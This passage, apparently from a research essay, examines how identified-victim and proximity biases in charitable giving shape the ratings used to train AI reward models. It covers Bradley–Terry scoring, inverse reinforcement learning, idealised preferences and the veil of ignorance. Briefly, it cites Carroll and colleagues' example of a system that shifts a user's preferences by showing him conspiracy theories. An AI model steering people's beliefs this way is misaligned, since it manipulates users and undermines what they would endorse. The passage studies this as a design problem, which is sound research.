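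The lower offers for Russian children could reflect a preference for compatriots or a penalty for Russians. Calling the children American barely raised offers compared with leaving their nationality out, while participants offered Russian children less than children about whom they knew nothing. These results suggest a penalty, but participants may have assumed that a sick child was American when no nationality was stated or when the child had a common American name. The experiment also can't separate the effect of foreignness from that of rivalry, because Americans in 2019 may have had views about Russia that they did not have about, say, Portugal.

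Kogut and Ritov reported in 2007 that people were especially willing to rescue a single identified compatriot. The American replication did not find this. Its participants favoured their own group to about the same extent whether one child or eight needed help.

### When distance meets identification

Kogut and colleagues expected distance to matter less when the victim is identified. In the earthquake survey, half of the respondents read about Giovanni, a young man who had lost his home, and the others read about many young people who had lost theirs. Among those who read about the group, each extra point of felt distance on a seven-point scale cut the odds of being willing to donate by about 40%. Felt distance made no significant difference among those who read about Giovanni. However, this may be because he was a single victim rather than because he was named, and some people may have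 said they felt far away to excuse not giving.

Two experiments in Israel avoided these problems by describing a single victim and assigning the distance at random. In one, 215 students at Ben-Gurion University imagined that a sick child lived in their neighbourhood, their town or elsewhere in their country. Distance reduced what they would give when the child had no name or picture, but made no significant difference when the child had both. In the other, 214 students each received ten one-shekel coins and could give some towards medicine for a desperately ill student. The student was from their own department, their university or just their country, and was identified only by two initials.

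| Where the ill student belonged | Average gift without initials | Average gift with initials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own department | 8.18 | 7.88 | −0.30 |
| Own university | 7.46 | 7.89 | +0.43 |
| Own country | 5.78 | 8.60 | +2.82 |

If this pattern is real, designers cannot correct the two biases separately, because the size of one depends on the other. The initials raised gifts by about one shekel on average across the three rows, but subtracting one shekel from every gift to an identified student would not work for every group. The identified student from the donor's own department would get 6.88 shekels, against 8.18 for the unidentified one, which leaves a bias against her. The identified student from elsewhere in the country would still get more than the unidentified one, at 7.60 against 5.78.

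Removing names from the files does not solve this either. Without initials, people gave 2.40 shekels less to recipients from the country as a whole than to recipients from the department. With initials, they gave slightly more. Raters who see only anonymous cases might therefore favour near people more strongly than raters who see names and faces. If a foundation hid identities to treat statistical victims fairly, the resulting system could treat distant victims less fairly.

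The evidence for the interaction is not strong. Each row of the table compares two groups of about 36 students. The test in this last experiment was one-tailed (p = .043), and the usual two-tailed test would give a p-value above .08. The largest difference depends on the average of 8.60 in the bottom row, where the standard deviation was 7.75. Students could add their own money to the ten coins, so a few large gifts may account for much of that average. The gifts also don't match how close students felt to the recipient very well. Students who weren't given initials felt slightly closer to someone from their country than to someone from their university, yet gave the compatriot 1.68 shekels less.

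The interaction may also hold only within the donor's own group. Kogut and colleagues kept every victim inside that group and varied only the group's size, to avoid setting "us" against "them". In the American replication, Russian children identified by name and photograph received smaller offers than unidentified ones. Other small studies of identification have replicated poorly, so a designer should test for the interaction by varying names and distance together in the same set of files, since testing each separately would miss it.

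### What remains when the facts are equal

People sometimes favour those near them because of beliefs about what their help will achieve. Touré-Tillery and Fishbach (2017), cited by Kogut and colleagues, found that people were more willing to help nearby causes because they expected to have more impact there. These beliefs predicted willingness to help even when they had no objective basis. A rater who prefers a local hospital only for this reason is not acting out of special concern for local people. If a distant hospital does equally good work, she is mistaken about the facts, and better information might change her choice without anyone questioning her values.

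The number of other possible helpers is also relevant. Everyone in a country could help a sick child there, but far fewer people live in the child's apartment building. Someone who gives less to the distant child may reasonably expect others to step in. Kogut and colleagues did not test this explanation, though it would fit the drop in gifts from the university level to the country level better than felt closeness does. This reason for giving less does not apply in the grant case if the foundation knows that nobody else will pay.

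Differences in need can also make people appear to favour those close to them. In the raw Indonesian data, generosity fell slightly with social distance, resembling a weaker version of the American pattern. The decline disappeared once Tiokhin and colleagues accounted for each recipient's need. A system trained on those choices without data on need might learn to favour friends, even though the villagers were favouring the poor.

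Some differences in giving remain after the facts are equalised. The American students still gave less to more distant people after Tiokhin and colleagues allowed for need and genetic relatedness. The Russian children had the same illness as the American ones, and the drug cost the same. Some participants may have assumed that other people would pay for the Russian children, but that seems unlikely to explain why they also felt less sympathy for them. These preferences look much more like partiality, or in the Russian case possibly hostility, than a judgement about where money does most good.

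Felt responsibility is harder to classify. In the Israeli experiment with real money, students felt less responsible for somebody from elsewhere in their country than for somebody from their own department, and identifying the recipient by initials did not significantly change this. Yet they gave at least as much to the identified compatriot as to the identified student from their department. A system trained only on these gifts would have no record of how responsible the students felt.

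## How a reward model learns the preference and why it cannot tell error from value

Developers usually record only which draft a rater picked, not her reasons. They turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers draft A to draft B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two drafts, and the rationality parameter β controls how closely choices follow the scores. Raters choose at random if β is zero and almost always pick the higher-scoring draft if β is very large. Developers usually give β one fixed value for all raters and comparisons, as Horter, Markham and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). With β fixed at 1, the probability depends only on the gap between the scores.

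### From 70% to a score

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the draft that funds the named child. Training adjusts the scores until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible. The usual measure is the average log loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to what raters chose. If the two drafts have equal scores, the loss is 0.693. If the child's draft scores 0.85 more, it drops to 0.611, and if the gap grows to 2 it climbs back to 0.727. The best fit is the gap at which the predicted probability equals the observed share:

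r(child) − r(eight) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The choices determine only this difference. Scores of 100.85 and 100 would fit the choices as well as 0.85 and 0, and if the developers had set β to 0.5, the gap would have doubled to about 1.69. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that even the differences hold only for the range of options that people compared.

A policy trained only to raise the score will recommend the named child every time, rather than seven times in ten. The raters who disagreed narrowed the gap between the drafts' scores, but the policy's advice depends only on which draft scores higher. A majority of 54%, the largest in the vaccine experiments, would give a gap of only 0.16 and lead to the same recommendation.

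### Two explanations for the same choices

A gap of 0.85 in favour of the named child may measure what raters value, or it could be the sum of a value and an error that point in opposite directions. For example, raters might value saving the eight more, by 1.0 on the same scale, while the photograph adds 1.85 towards the named child when they choose.

| Explanation | Value gap in the child's favour | Push from salience | Total | Share choosing the child | Whom the raters' values favour |
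|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters value the child's rescue more | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% | The named child |
| The photograph sways raters who value the eight more | −1.0 | 1.85 | 0.85 | 70% | The eight |

The two explanations predict the same choices, so adding more raters cannot show which is right. But a system that optimises the raters' values would fund one child if the first explanation is right and eight other children if the second is.

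The standard formula can account for careless raters but not for the salience explanation, in which the same photograph pushes raters in the same direction. β multiplies the score gap, so lowering it moves the predicted share towards 50% but never past it. Whatever positive value the developers choose for β, the draft that most raters picked gets the higher score.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses a more general formula that allows for this. The log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ*, where Δ* is the difference in value that a rater would find after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β now varies with how much attention the rater gives to that difference, and η covers whatever else tips the choice, such as the order of the drafts or a striking picture. In the salience explanation, η is 1.85 and βΔ* is −1.0.

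Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate these quantities. For any values of the drafts and any levels of attention, η can be set to whatever is left over, and the result fits the data perfectly. Choices from a million more raters would make the estimate of 0.85 more precise, but we still couldn't tell what it consists of. Developers could start with a prior that favours one split, but the raters' choices would never correct that prior if it were wrong.

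An even split between two drafts is just as ambiguous. The raters may find them about equally good, or they may have missed a large difference because the number of lives saved was in a dull paragraph near the end.

Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank options differently from the majority. In Xing's example, three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and most people choose the better option in every pair but attend much more closely to some pairs than to others. Suppose that for the foundation these are, in order, the prevention programme, the named child and a new office carpet. With one version of Xing's numbers, 60% of raters prefer the programme to the child, 88% prefer the child to the carpet, and only 60% prefer the programme to the carpet, because the programme's benefits are easy to miss. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.11 for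 the child, 0.98 for the programme and 0 for the carpet. The child scores higher than the programme because so many raters preferred her to the carpet, even though most preferred the programme when they compared the two directly.

This distortion may be small in practice. Xing looked for it in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. No single set of scores could account for the votes (p = .008), but the best set lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. Pooling different people and questions could also have caused some of that misfit.

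### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The ambiguity extends beyond the Bradley–Terry model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only what she does. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour. On this view, the raters' choices are consistent with wanting all nine children to die, provided the raters are bad enough at acting on what they want.

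The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer can't help. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the theorem to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

When several theories fit the facts equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would make it possible to infer what a person wants from her behaviour. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any pair that reproduces the person's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner is a list of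 what she does. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does and does it perfectly.

A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to give the size of each error. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, the account would have to explain, for instance, why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Every sensible account also has a reversed version of nearly the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of what she seems to want and systematically acts against her own wants.

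In the grant case, the simpler explanation is that raters value the child's rescue more, since it needs one number where the salience explanation needs two. But the same reasoning would imply that the graduate student who missed the deadline wanted to miss it. A strong enough preference for simple explanations amounts to assuming that people always do what they want.

The argument has weak points. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive one in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal reasons for thinking that sensible accounts are longer, and they call the claim a conjecture. A critic could also fairly object that no designer would take seriously a planner that ignores what the person wants. But ruling out absurd planners would not settle the grant case, because both explanations of the 70% are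 ordinary.

People do infer one another's wants and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can do this because they share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable want and what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone. These assumptions help with the missed deadline, which almost everybody would call a mistake, but they help less with the named child, because scholars disagree about whether favouring her is irrational or admirable.

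### Describing the errors in advance

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already written two particular errors into the model, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Someone who discounts like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. She may or may not foresee this switch and avoid the temptation.

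Their program modelled many possible people, each with different tastes, beliefs, discount rates and levels of randomness. It calculated how likely each was to take an observed route through a small grid of streets and restaurants, then used Bayes' rule to work out which people were most probable.

In one test, a person ate at a donut chain twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, because she had taken a long detour to get there that avoided passing a donut shop. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points, so opinion was close to evenly split.

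The model could reach this conclusion partly because her route showed signs of temptation, which a click on a draft does not. Evans and colleagues had also decided beforehand that her undiscounted preferences were her real ones, which seems reasonable for a choice about lunch. A designer could add a salience term to the grant model in the same way, but calling it an error would assume an answer to the question he hoped to settle with the data.

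### Learning the errors from data

People make many errors that nobody has described, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn how people plan. They simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares gave rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planning and then used it to infer the rewards. They scored each method by how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

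Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that a person's values and biases cannot both be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the person plans nearly optimally or that the researchers already know what the person wants in some of the tasks.

| What the method assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
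|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| People plan well, with random noise | 79.7% |
| Errors unknown, wants known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Errors unknown, training starts from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Errors unknown, no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the errors therefore worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned imprecisely, which greatly reduced the reward recovered. When the simulated people planned perfectly, an exact model of them recovered 98.1% of the reward, whereas the two learning methods recovered about 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the errors and recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about biases.

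The last row of the table is the most relevant to a reward model. For the people who planned perfectly, the method with no near-optimal starting point predicted 72% of their moves on new grids, and the method with one predicted 64%. The better predictor had inferred almost worthless rewards. Developers often check a reward model by testing how well it predicts choices held back from training. A reward model could pass that test and still be quite wrong about what raters value.

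Neither assumption is easy to apply to the grant. If developers assume that raters choose nearly optimally, they largely rule out an error of 1.85 that reverses a preference of 1.0. Assuming that they know what raters want in some tasks is more promising. For example, developers could pay raters for correctly saying which of two programmes saves more children, and measure how far a photograph misleads them. They would then have to assume that the photograph has the same effect when raters are not paid for correct answers and are free to care about the child.

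### What a wrong model of error costs

Later researchers asked how accurate a model of human error has to be. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that a small, deliberately constructed bias can cause an arbitrarily large mistake about the reward, but that under assumptions they consider reasonable the mistake grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, where they find that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Their longer study of the same year, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adds that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of misspecification.

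People's irrationality can help a system learn what they want, if the system models that irrationality correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which certain biased people revealed more about their wants than rational people did. For example, a short-sighted person may act differently under two rewards when a rational person would act the same under both. This is encouraging for well-understood errors such as short-sightedness, but the evidence is mixed on whether photographs have an average effect to model.

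Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey decades of work in economics and machine learning and find that both fields have this problem, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The methods can still be useful. Rawat and Rust cite a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route recommendations by 16% to 24%. A driver who takes the coast road out of habit and one who takes it for the view will probably both be happy to have it recommended. The grant is different because the raters' values and their errors may favour different children.

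### What could break the tie

Developers can make assumptions about which influences are errors. Horter and colleagues, who reduce β for choices that look biased, assume that people have true preferences which a bias can hide. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that a method can separate legitimate features from spurious ones. The proof requires that every legitimate feature matters to every rater and that no spurious feature influences all of them. The second condition would fail if photographs were a spurious influence but swayed every rater. And if only raters from the child's town cared that she lived there, her town could not count as legitimate. Someone who thinks that people owe more to their neighbours, but nothing extra to a person whose photograph they have seen, would want the town to count as legitimate and the photograph as spurious.

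More evidence about the raters would narrow the possibilities. If the name and photograph add 1.85 and raters otherwise favour the eight by 1.0, removing the name and photograph should cut the share choosing the one child from 70% to about 27%. That drop would show how strongly identification affects choices, but not whether the effect is an error, because raters who sincerely believe that an identified child has a stronger claim would produce the same drop.

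Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that experiments can expose some biases and may miss others. They model a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, but may misperceive them. Suppose a user always recognises success but mistakes 30% of failures for successes. If an option works half the time, this user will act exactly like an accurate user whose option works 65% of the time, so we can't tell the two apart from their choices, however many we record.

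Confirmation bias is easier to detect because it grows with the user's confidence. An observer can make the favoured option fail repeatedly, until an accurate user gives up on it and a biased one keeps choosing it. This might help with raters who favour a local hospital because they overestimate its results. But a rater who stands by the hospital through a run of failures may be loyal to it. A photograph's effect on raters is probably closer to a fixed distortion, which this kind of test can fail to detect.

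Response times and eye movements provide information that choices leave out. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so a slow choice suggested a small difference. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, slightly more than the whole gap in the grant case. But people may look longer at what they already mean to choose. The angle task had a correct answer, so Xing could tell when attention had misled somebody. Looking longer at the child's photograph, however, might distort a rater's judgement or help her understand what is at stake.

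Armstrong and Mindermann also consider observing how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning differs, and an observer who could follow it could tell what she wanted. The observer would need to know what each step in that reasoning means, which for a human rater would require understanding signals in the brain.

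Developers can also ask raters for their reasons, or ask them to choose again the next day. If the answers conflict, somebody has to decide which to follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this a normative choice. In their example, Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he will come to believe them and want more. Most people would side with the earlier Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable, so the structure alone may not show which preferences should count.

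The same difficulty arises when a rater chooses the named child in the afternoon, with the photograph in front of her, and the eight the next morning. Someone who thinks the photograph clouded her judgement will follow the morning's answer, and someone who thinks it made the child's need real to her will follow the afternoon's. The designers might instead decide for themselves whether identification is a good enough reason to save one child rather than eight. They would then not need to know which explanation of the 70% is true, but they would no longer be learning this value from the raters.

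## Whether people stand by these preferences on reflection

Designers who do not want to decide the grant case themselves could ask what the raters would choose under better conditions, for example with more information or after a night's sleep. Philosophers call such a choice an idealised preference. On this proposal, favouring the named child is an error if the raters would stop doing it under those conditions, and a value if they would continue. The designers would still be learning from the raters, but they would need more evidence than the raters' clicks.

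### From ideal observers to extrapolated volition

In the eighteenth century Adam Smith advised people to judge their own conduct as an impartial spectator would. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth used a similar figure, the ideal observer, to define right action. Roughly, an act is right if the ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly at once. The observer is also consistent, dispassionate and "disinterested", by which Firth meant having no special interest in any particular person.

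Later philosophers idealised the person herself instead of a spectator. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. This test leaves more room for partiality, because a mother could learn everything about the world's children and still care most about her own.

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal called coherent extrapolated volition for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act where different people's answers agree. People might well agree that parents may put their own children first. But two parents with one dose of medicine between them would probably still disagree about whose child should get it, however much they knew.

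Nobody can carry out that extrapolation. In *How AI Can AID Bioethics* (2021), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg set out a more practical proposal for hospitals that must decide who gets a donated kidney. Researchers would ask people which features of patients should matter, collect their judgements about pairs of patients and train a model on those judgements. They would then correct the model for ignorance, confusion and partiality (or bias). For example, if race influenced people's choices even though they said it shouldn't, the researchers could remove its influence.

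### Comparing the options side by side

A simple way to improve the conditions is to show people what they are giving up. In separate evaluation, each person judges one option without seeing the other, and in joint evaluation, each person judges the two side by side. Kogut and Ritov compared these methods in an experiment with 185 students, who had each just earned 20 shekels and could give some of it to sick children. All the children were identified by name and photograph, so the experiment tested the preference for one child over a group, not the effect of identification.

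| What students saw | Average gift to the one child | Average gift to the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of the two appeals | 9.50 | 5.60 |
| Both, and could give to both | 2.45 | 3.04 |
| Both, but could give to only one | 2.29 | 5.29 |

The preference for the one child disappeared when students saw both appeals and reversed when they had to choose. Among the 62 who had to choose, about 28 gave to the group, about 14 gave to the single child and a third gave nothing. (The text of the article puts the split at 43 to 19, which leaves no room for the people who gave nothing.)

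The comparison seems to have reduced concern for the one child without increasing concern for the seven. Students who saw only the single child gave more than students who saw both appeals gave to the two combined, and the seven never received more than when students saw them alone. Similarly, teaching people about the identified-victim effect reduced gifts to Rokia and left gifts to the millions almost unchanged.

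The American replication by Majumder and colleagues repeated a companion study that had no side-by-side condition. Erlandsson (2021) ran a broader test in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, with 9,187 online participants across ten studies. Participants read about medical projects that differed in one respect, such as whether the patients were identified. Some judged a single project, some rated two and divided money between them, and some had to choose one of the two. Between 62 and 130 people made each of the choices below.

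| Patients in the first project | Share choosing it when both treat equally many | Share choosing it when it treats fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Identified children with cancer, not unidentified ones | 73% (3 against 3) | 13% (1 against 3) |
| Identified adults with COVID-19, not unidentified ones | 65% (3 against 3) | 13% (1 against 3) |
| The participant's relatives, not strangers | 86% (3 against 3) | 70% (1 against 3) |
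| Americans, not Poles | 85% (6 against 6) | 47% (4 against 6) |
| People ill now, not in a year's time | 99% (6 against 6) | 80% (4 against 6) |

Identification worked as a tie-breaker. Most people chose the identified patients when that didn't reduce the number treated, but very few did when it meant treating one patient instead of three. But most people chose one relative over three strangers. The figure for compatriots is harder to compare with these, because choosing the Americans meant treating only a third fewer patients.

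The choices were hypothetical, and participants had to make one. Erlandsson offered indifferent participants a random-number generator but did not record how many used it.

Raters who compare two drafts about the same grant see both options. If they behaved like Erlandsson's participants, a large majority would favour the eight. In the study by Wiss and colleagues, far more people kept the vaccine for the named boy, but the dose was already going to him. A 70% majority for the named child would therefore need an explanation other than her name. Timing is a plausible one, because she is ill today and the prevention programme saves children who would die later. Erlandsson's participants showed no preference for treating people now when they saw only one project, but a strong one when they compared projects, so joint evaluation does not always help the larger group.

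Raters who score one draft at a time may respond differently. Erlandsson's participants who saw a single project rated three identified patients about 0.4 standard deviations higher than three unidentified ones, but did not set aside significantly more money for them. They rated one identified patient about as highly as three unidentified ones.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles for their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, applied this "veil of ignorance" to particular dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first said what they would want if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. They then answered the ordinary version of the dilemma and were more likely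 than other participants to choose the option that did the most good overall.

In an experiment Huang described to Brancaccio and Shin (2020) in *Want to be fair?*, participants chose whether a real $200 donation would go to an American charity or an Indian one. Those asked to reason behind a veil of ignorance imagined having a one-in-three chance of being someone the American charity would help and a two-in-three chance of being someone the Indian charity would help. This exercise made them more likely to choose the Indian charity, which was the more effective one, so people seem to favour compatriots somewhat less under these conditions.

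The veil also changed what people wanted for their own age group. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people in one study and 1,276 in another which COVID-19 patients should get a ventilator when there are too few. Older people opposed giving priority to the young until they had considered the question as if they didn't know their own age.

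Some of the other dilemmas are weaker evidence about impartiality. In one, participants decided whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* reports that people who were more willing to sacrifice one person for many did not hold more impartial views about helping strangers.

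The preference for saving the larger number behind the veil is also unsurprising. Someone equally likely to be any of the nine children in the grant case has an 8/9 chance of survival if the foundation funds the programme and a 1/9 chance if it pays for the treatment, so even a completely selfish person would pick the programme. Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. That seems too strong, because giving everyone equal odds already assumes that everyone counts equally. Rawls did not let people behind the veil assign odds to their positions, and thought they would reject utilitarianism.

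People kept to the impartial answer when they were no longer reasoning behind the veil of ignorance. Huang and her co-authors ruled out several simpler explanations, including anchoring on the first answer and practice at reasoning about probabilities. But none of their four kinds of dilemma involved choosing between helping one's own child and helping a stranger's.

### Judging people who help their relatives

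People might favour relatives out of weakness and disapprove of others who do the same. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, asked Americans to judge characters in everyday stories. In one, John helps a new neighbour carry in her furniture. She is either a stranger or a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years. In other versions, the stranger and the cousin are both moving in, and John helps only one.

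The table gives the differences in how morally good participants thought the helper was, in standard deviations.

| Participants | One person needs help: advantage of helping a stranger | Both need help: advantage of helping the relative |
|---|---|---|
| 209 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 193 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 304 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.46 |
| 305 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.35 |

People thought slightly better of someone who helped a stranger when nobody else needed help, but this result is fragile. It was absent from the last three of the five studies and reappeared only when McManus and his co-authors pooled them all. The preference for helping the relative when both needed help was larger and appeared every time. (This is not a contrast between separate and joint evaluation, since every participant read both kinds of story.)

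Participants' views about duty fit this pattern. In the fourth study, they rated a person who helped a relative instead of a stranger 0.62 standard deviations higher on fulfilling an obligation. They also judged people who stayed at home playing video games more harshly for failing to help a relative than for failing to help a stranger.

But participants did not condemn John for choosing the stranger. In the first study, they rated characters who chose the stranger 4.91 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant neither good nor bad, and those who chose the relative 5.35. So they seem to have thought that helping the cousin was better, but not that helping the stranger was wrong.

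The judgement reversed when the helper's role called for impartiality. In the fifth study, half of the 388 participants read about people such as Debbie, a professor who has time to meet either her cousin's daughter or another student, but not both. These participants thought better of her if she met the unrelated student.

This is decent evidence that many Americans approve of favouring relatives, at least in private life and for small favours such as moving furniture. Erlandsson's participants also favoured relatives for medical treatment, even when two other patients lost out as a result. Neither study gave people long to think or showed them opposing arguments.

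### Whether there is a settled preference to recover

The students who gave more to one child than to seven when the cases were presented separately, but more to seven when they had to choose, look inconsistent. Inconsistency alone does not show which response was the mistake. In one experiment, students valued a coffee mug at $7.12 when they already owned it and at $3.12 when they could choose between the mug and money. Owning a mug for a few minutes hardly seems to justify the difference, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

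In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) use this example against economists who try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. They argue that these economists picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, removing the shell would reveal the agent's complete and consistent preferences, but psychologists have found no such agent.

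In Infante and colleagues' main example, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not settle which is better overall, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of reasoning that he would break by taking it. If there is none, Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit for the cafeteria's manager to discover.

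Erlandsson's results for relatives may be a case of this kind. Most people who had to choose between a project helping one relative and a project helping three strangers chose the relative. People who rated the two projects side by side gave the one for strangers a higher score, but split money about evenly between them. Each group saw the same facts. A designer would have to decide which of these responses to treat as people's real preference, and there may be no correct choice.

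Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as buying energy from one supplier when another sells exactly the same thing for less. A rater who chose the named child because she misread eight as one would be making a similar mistake. Infante and colleagues also have no objection to adjusting inconsistent choices to fit a usable model, which they call regularisation, provided that nobody claims to have found the person's true preferences. A foundation could adopt the rule "count each child equally" on this basis, but it would have to defend the rule as its own.

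*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how she reasons. If someone believes that a photograph shouldn't matter but chooses by it anyway, her attitudes don't fit together, and we can say so without imagining a second person inside her. This helps, but she could restore the fit either by changing her choice or by deciding that the photograph matters after all.

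The objection is stronger for relatives than for identified strangers. When people compared one identified patient with three unidentified ones, they strongly favoured the three in their ratings, divisions of money and choices.

### How the conditions can decide the answer

Firth's ideal observer could never favour a daughter over a stranger's child, because Firth defined the observer as having no special interest in anyone. Designers create the same problem if they treat partiality, like ignorance and confusion, as something to correct. Correcting partiality is reasonable when a hospital allocates kidneys, since the surgeon's cousin should wait her turn. But when a father is deciding how to spend his savings, it would reject his preference for his own child before anyone had asked whether he stands by it on reflection.

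Side-by-side comparison can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In an experiment that Erlandsson describes, people who saw only one dictionary would pay more if it was pristine and had 5,000 entries than if it had 10,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both preferred the larger one, because it is hard to tell whether 5,000 entries is a lot without a comparison. The number of patients a project treats is also hard to judge alone and easy to judge in a comparison. Almost the reverse is true of a relationship, because a table of projects shows it only as the word "relatives" and leaves out the years a father has spent with his daughter and what she expects of him.

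When people apply the veil of ignorance to a single case, it hides their relationships completely, but they can also use it to choose rules. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* takes up a proposal to choose the principles that govern AI this way, instead of collecting people's choices case by case. Someone who didn't know whose parent or child she would be might well choose a rule that lets parents put their own children first, since most children would benefit from it. She would be less likely to choose a rule that favours whoever has a photograph on file, because she would have no reason to expect the photograph to be hers.

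Better conditions can also change the person so much that it is unclear why her new opinion should count. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life if he took it up. They compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should follow. Some rules led the system to influence people in undesirable ways, and the others were so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations.

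Requiring raters to imagine everyone affected equally vividly, as Firth's observer can, seems fairer to both leanings than most other conditions. A designer could approximate this by giving raters a name, a photograph and a story for each of the eight children as well as for the one. Nobody knows who the eight will be, so the details would have to come from children whom similar programmes had saved. A rater who favoured the named child only because she could picture her would lose that reason, but a father who learned just as much about eight other children would still have a reason to favour his daughter, because he is her father.

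## Whether closeness can justify giving priority

A father who knows eight other children's stories as well as his daughter's, and still puts her first, is making no mistake by his own standards, but he could still be wrong. Many people have thought hard about a racial preference and kept it, and no designer should build an AI system to preserve it. Whether a system should preserve the father's preference depends on whether being a child's father is a good reason to favour her, and the same test applies to being her neighbour or compatriot.

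### Ten yards or ten thousand miles

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries had a duty to help them. He relied on the modest-sounding principle that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes hardly matter compared with a death. The principle makes no exception for distance, so it also applies to a refugee ten thousand miles away.

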